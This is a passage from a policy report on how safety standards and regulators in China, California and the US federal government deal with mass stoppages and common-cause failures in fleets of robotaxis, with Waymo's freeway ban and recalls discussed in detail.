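**UL 4600**, an American standard for autonomous products, is based on the safety case. It lists topics the case must address and calls for independent assessment, but sets no pass mark. It also uses safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim in the case still holds after the product enters service. It is the easiest of the four to extend to fleets, because a developer can include remote staff, communications and recovery crews wherever safety depends on them. The developer and the assessor still determine how thoroughly the case covers a mass stop.

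**ISO 21448** covers harm from a system that works as designed, but whose design is inadequate for the situation. Engineers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour and try to reduce the number of dangerous scenarios, both known and undiscovered. One such condition could arise when two vehicles running the same software meet at a narrow gap. But the analysis normally starts from the functions of one vehicle, so an engineer could complete it properly without asking what happens when 500 vehicles meet the same condition.

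**ISO/TS 5083**, published in 2025, gives guidance on designing and testing self-driving cars and trucks, and combines work on electronic faults, inadequate design and cybersecurity into one process. It too focuses on the automated vehicle rather than a fleet's combined effect on a city.

**ISO 10218:2025** covers industrial robots, with one part on the robot itself and another on the complete installation. The installer has to assess the hazards of the whole workspace, including those that arise between machines. This is closer to a fleet-level analysis than what is usually done for cars, and it is feasible because the installer knows which machines are there and can fence them off. The standard is written mainly for robot arms, and driverless warehouse trucks come under ISO 3691-4.

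None of these four standards limits how many machines may stop at once. That leaves regulators to set a limit, and they have so far mostly responded after something went wrong.

### China's pause and its new standard

A few weeks after Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China suspended new permits for autonomous driving nationwide. Gioino (2026) reports in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* that companies could not add to their fleets, start new tests or expand to more cities. The authorisations were in force again by 23 July, according to San Vicente (2026) in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*.

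The pause affected companies whose cars had kept running. Baidu had not published the cause, so outsiders could not rule out that other fleets had the same weakness, though the pause seems unfair to those companies if the fault was Baidu's alone. Stopping expansion also limits the damage from any future mass stop, whatever its cause, because the number of cars that can fail together stays the same, but it does not fix the cars already on the road.

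A more lasting response is a mandatory national standard for automated driving systems, which China was already preparing before the Wuhan stoppage. The industry ministry published a draft for approval on 17 June and allowed one week for comments, according to LexisNexis' *MIIT Seeks Comments on Intelligent and Connected Vehicle* (2026). The draft required a car to choose a reasonable response using its own systems when communication was unstable or remote assistance failed, 凤凰网科技 reported.

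The clause's effect depends on how inspectors interpret "reasonable". When the cars in Wuhan lost contact, they may well have followed a local rule to stop where they were. The clause changes little if inspectors accept that as reasonable on an expressway, but it addresses the most dangerous part of the Wuhan stoppage if they require cars to move out of traffic first.

China approved the final version, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July, and it is due to take effect on 1 July 2027. China Central Television's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026) summarises its contents. The standard covers passenger and goods vehicles that drive themselves, whether or not a person has to be ready to take over. Each system must be at least as safe as a qualified, attentive human driver. The standard also specifies when and how a car must perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre. The summary does not mention the clause on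 failed communication. Even without that clause, a car that stops in a fast lane because it has lost its connection would struggle to meet the human-driver requirement, since an attentive human keeps driving when a phone loses its signal.

Inspectors will review the manufacturer's safety management and a safety file for each product, similar in purpose to a safety case. Independent laboratories will then test the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on public roads. These tests could include several automated cars at once, but a benchmark based on one attentive driver does not require that. If a network failure made a thousand cars pull over, each could do so correctly and together they could still fill every bus stop and hard shoulder in a district.

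The United Nations approved a global technical regulation on automated driving systems in June 2026. China Central Television says that China led the drafting and that the Chinese standard is consistent with the regulation's core requirements but more detailed, with a common set of test scenarios. The regulation binds operators only once countries write it into their own law, so its effect on fleets will depend on what each country adds.

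### California's emergency rules and freeway ban

California's AB 1777, which has applied since July 2026, treats a fleet of driverless cars as a unit. Companies must provide a telephone line for emergency services and a way for officers beside a car to talk to remote staff. Emergency officials can also send a company a message marking out an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. If a car breaks a traffic law, police can issue a notice to the company, since there is no driver to ticket.

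San Francisco officials had raised this law at the March hearing on the blackout, where they called Waymo's response times unacceptably slow, according to SFCTA. The two-minute rule would help most when a fire crew needs one street and the cars are working normally. It might not be enough in a blackout, because cars stuck at dark signals may need help from remote staff to leave. The law would work better alongside a limit on how long a car may block a lane, whatever the reason.

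The state's Department of Motor Vehicles used a different power in November. After Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones on 18 May, the company accepted restrictions and made changes. Three of its cars later entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic. Officers do this to create a safe gap for clearing debris or an accident, Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

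On 11 November, the department barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will last until the company shows it has corrected the problem, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo then also stopped using freeways in its other markets. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, quotes the company as saying that nobody was hurt at the construction site and no car collided with anything.

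The cars in a driverless fleet share their software, so an error by one is evidence about the rest. Banning the whole fleet over a few cars can therefore make sense, though it would make little sense with human drivers. Waymo's recall papers list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. If incidents occurred independently at the earlier rate, the chance of three or more on any given day would be about 1 in 700. The three incidents are better understood as the result of one weakness that several cars shared, which would make them a common-cause failure. Alternatively, one car may have followed another past the cones, which would be a small cascade if the second car would have stayed out on its own. Waymo's logs could show which happened.

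Waymo updated its software on 6 November to keep cars away from closed lanes, so it matters whether the three entries happened before or after the update. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates them to 5 November, but the recall papers date them to 9 November, and KQED's report on 17 November places them in the previous week. The later date is therefore more likely, which would mean the update had not solved the problem.

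### Recalls and federal law

Waymo filed two national recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its entire fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns junctions where a person directs traffic. The second recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) adds that Waymo had completed the update for these junctions on 6 November, almost two weeks before filing the recall. It was still working on a remedy for the freeway problem, and its cars are staying off freeways for now.

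A software recall can reach every car much faster than one that requires a garage visit. Waymo also owns the affected cars, so it doesn't have to persuade thousands of owners to install the update. A faulty update can spread just as quickly. Releasing it in stages would limit that risk but leave some cars with the known defect for longer.

The freeway recall was Waymo's second over construction zones in 2026. The first covered 3,871 vehicles, according to NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* reports that it followed several events, including one on 11 April and five on 19 April. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says that a car might fail to recognise a construction zone, or might enter one because it gave too much weight to avoiding another hazard.

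NHTSA has also begun to examine whether an earlier remedy worked. In November, it opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 Waymo cars after numerous incidents in which they passed stopped school buses. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had deployed a fix. Together with the events on Route 101, they give regulators good reason to require evidence that an update works before treating the problem as closed. Waymo, however, calls the recalls "standard steps" in refining its technology and says its data confirm that it is making roads safer, in a statement quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

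Recalls are poorly suited to many fleet failures because they address defects in vehicles, and an understaffed assistance centre can strand cars that have no defect. Federal crash reporting has a similar gap, since NHTSA's requirement that companies report crashes involving automated driving systems doesn't cover a car that blocks an ambulance without hitting anything.

Congress could give the agency broader duties. But Gioino reported in May 2026 that the United States had no federal safety law for autonomous vehicles and that the latest attempt, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, was still a draft. Earlier versions failed in 2017 and 2021. States have therefore done much of the regulating, and one state's decision can have national effects, as Waymo's withdrawal from freeways elsewhere shows.

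### Who should prepare for a mass stop

Cities want duties that apply to the whole fleet because they bear much of the burden when it fails. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads San Francisco's emergency department, complained at the March hearing that police and firefighters had to move stranded cars and were becoming "a default roadside assistance". Waymo's representatives agreed that the company relied too much on emergency crews for this.

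There was agreement on the principle, but SFCTA reports that Waymo declined to give its ratio of remote staff to cars or to say when it would have more capacity. Without this information, a city cannot judge whether the next blackout would go better. San Francisco has little power to demand it because California regulates robotaxis at the state level.

Operators have reasonable objections to fleet-level duties. They don't control the power grid or the mobile network, and requiring them to keep hundreds of staff ready for an event that occurs once every several years would raise fares. Human drivers also block junctions in a blackout, and nobody requires a delivery company to prove that its vans won't. If robotaxis do cause far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a rule that delays their expansion could lead to more injuries than it prevents.

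The comparison with delivery vans is the weakest of these. A van driver whose phone stops working can still pull over, and a thousand drivers will not all make the same mistake in the same minute. The concern about cost is more serious, and it is a reason to prefer rules that set a result and let the company choose the method. A limit on how long a fleet may block a lane would let one operator hire more staff and another build cars that need less help, whereas a fixed ratio of staff to cars would penalise the second operator for its better engineering.

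A further objection is that companies need to keep this information secret. That is hard to defend for simple figures, such as the largest number of cars stopped at once or the time taken to clear them, since Waymo has published the number of stoppages after first withholding it. Details of the driving software deserve more protection, and an independent assessor could examine them in confidence.

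Cities and operators can settle some of this without new laws. San Francisco's supervisors have asked Waymo and the city's agencies to develop joint emergency procedures, with help from a federal grant. Testing different companies' cars together is harder, because a company would need its rivals' software. A public laboratory with each company's current software could simulate their cars on the same street, search for collisions and standstills as EVITA does, and give each company only the results involving its own cars.
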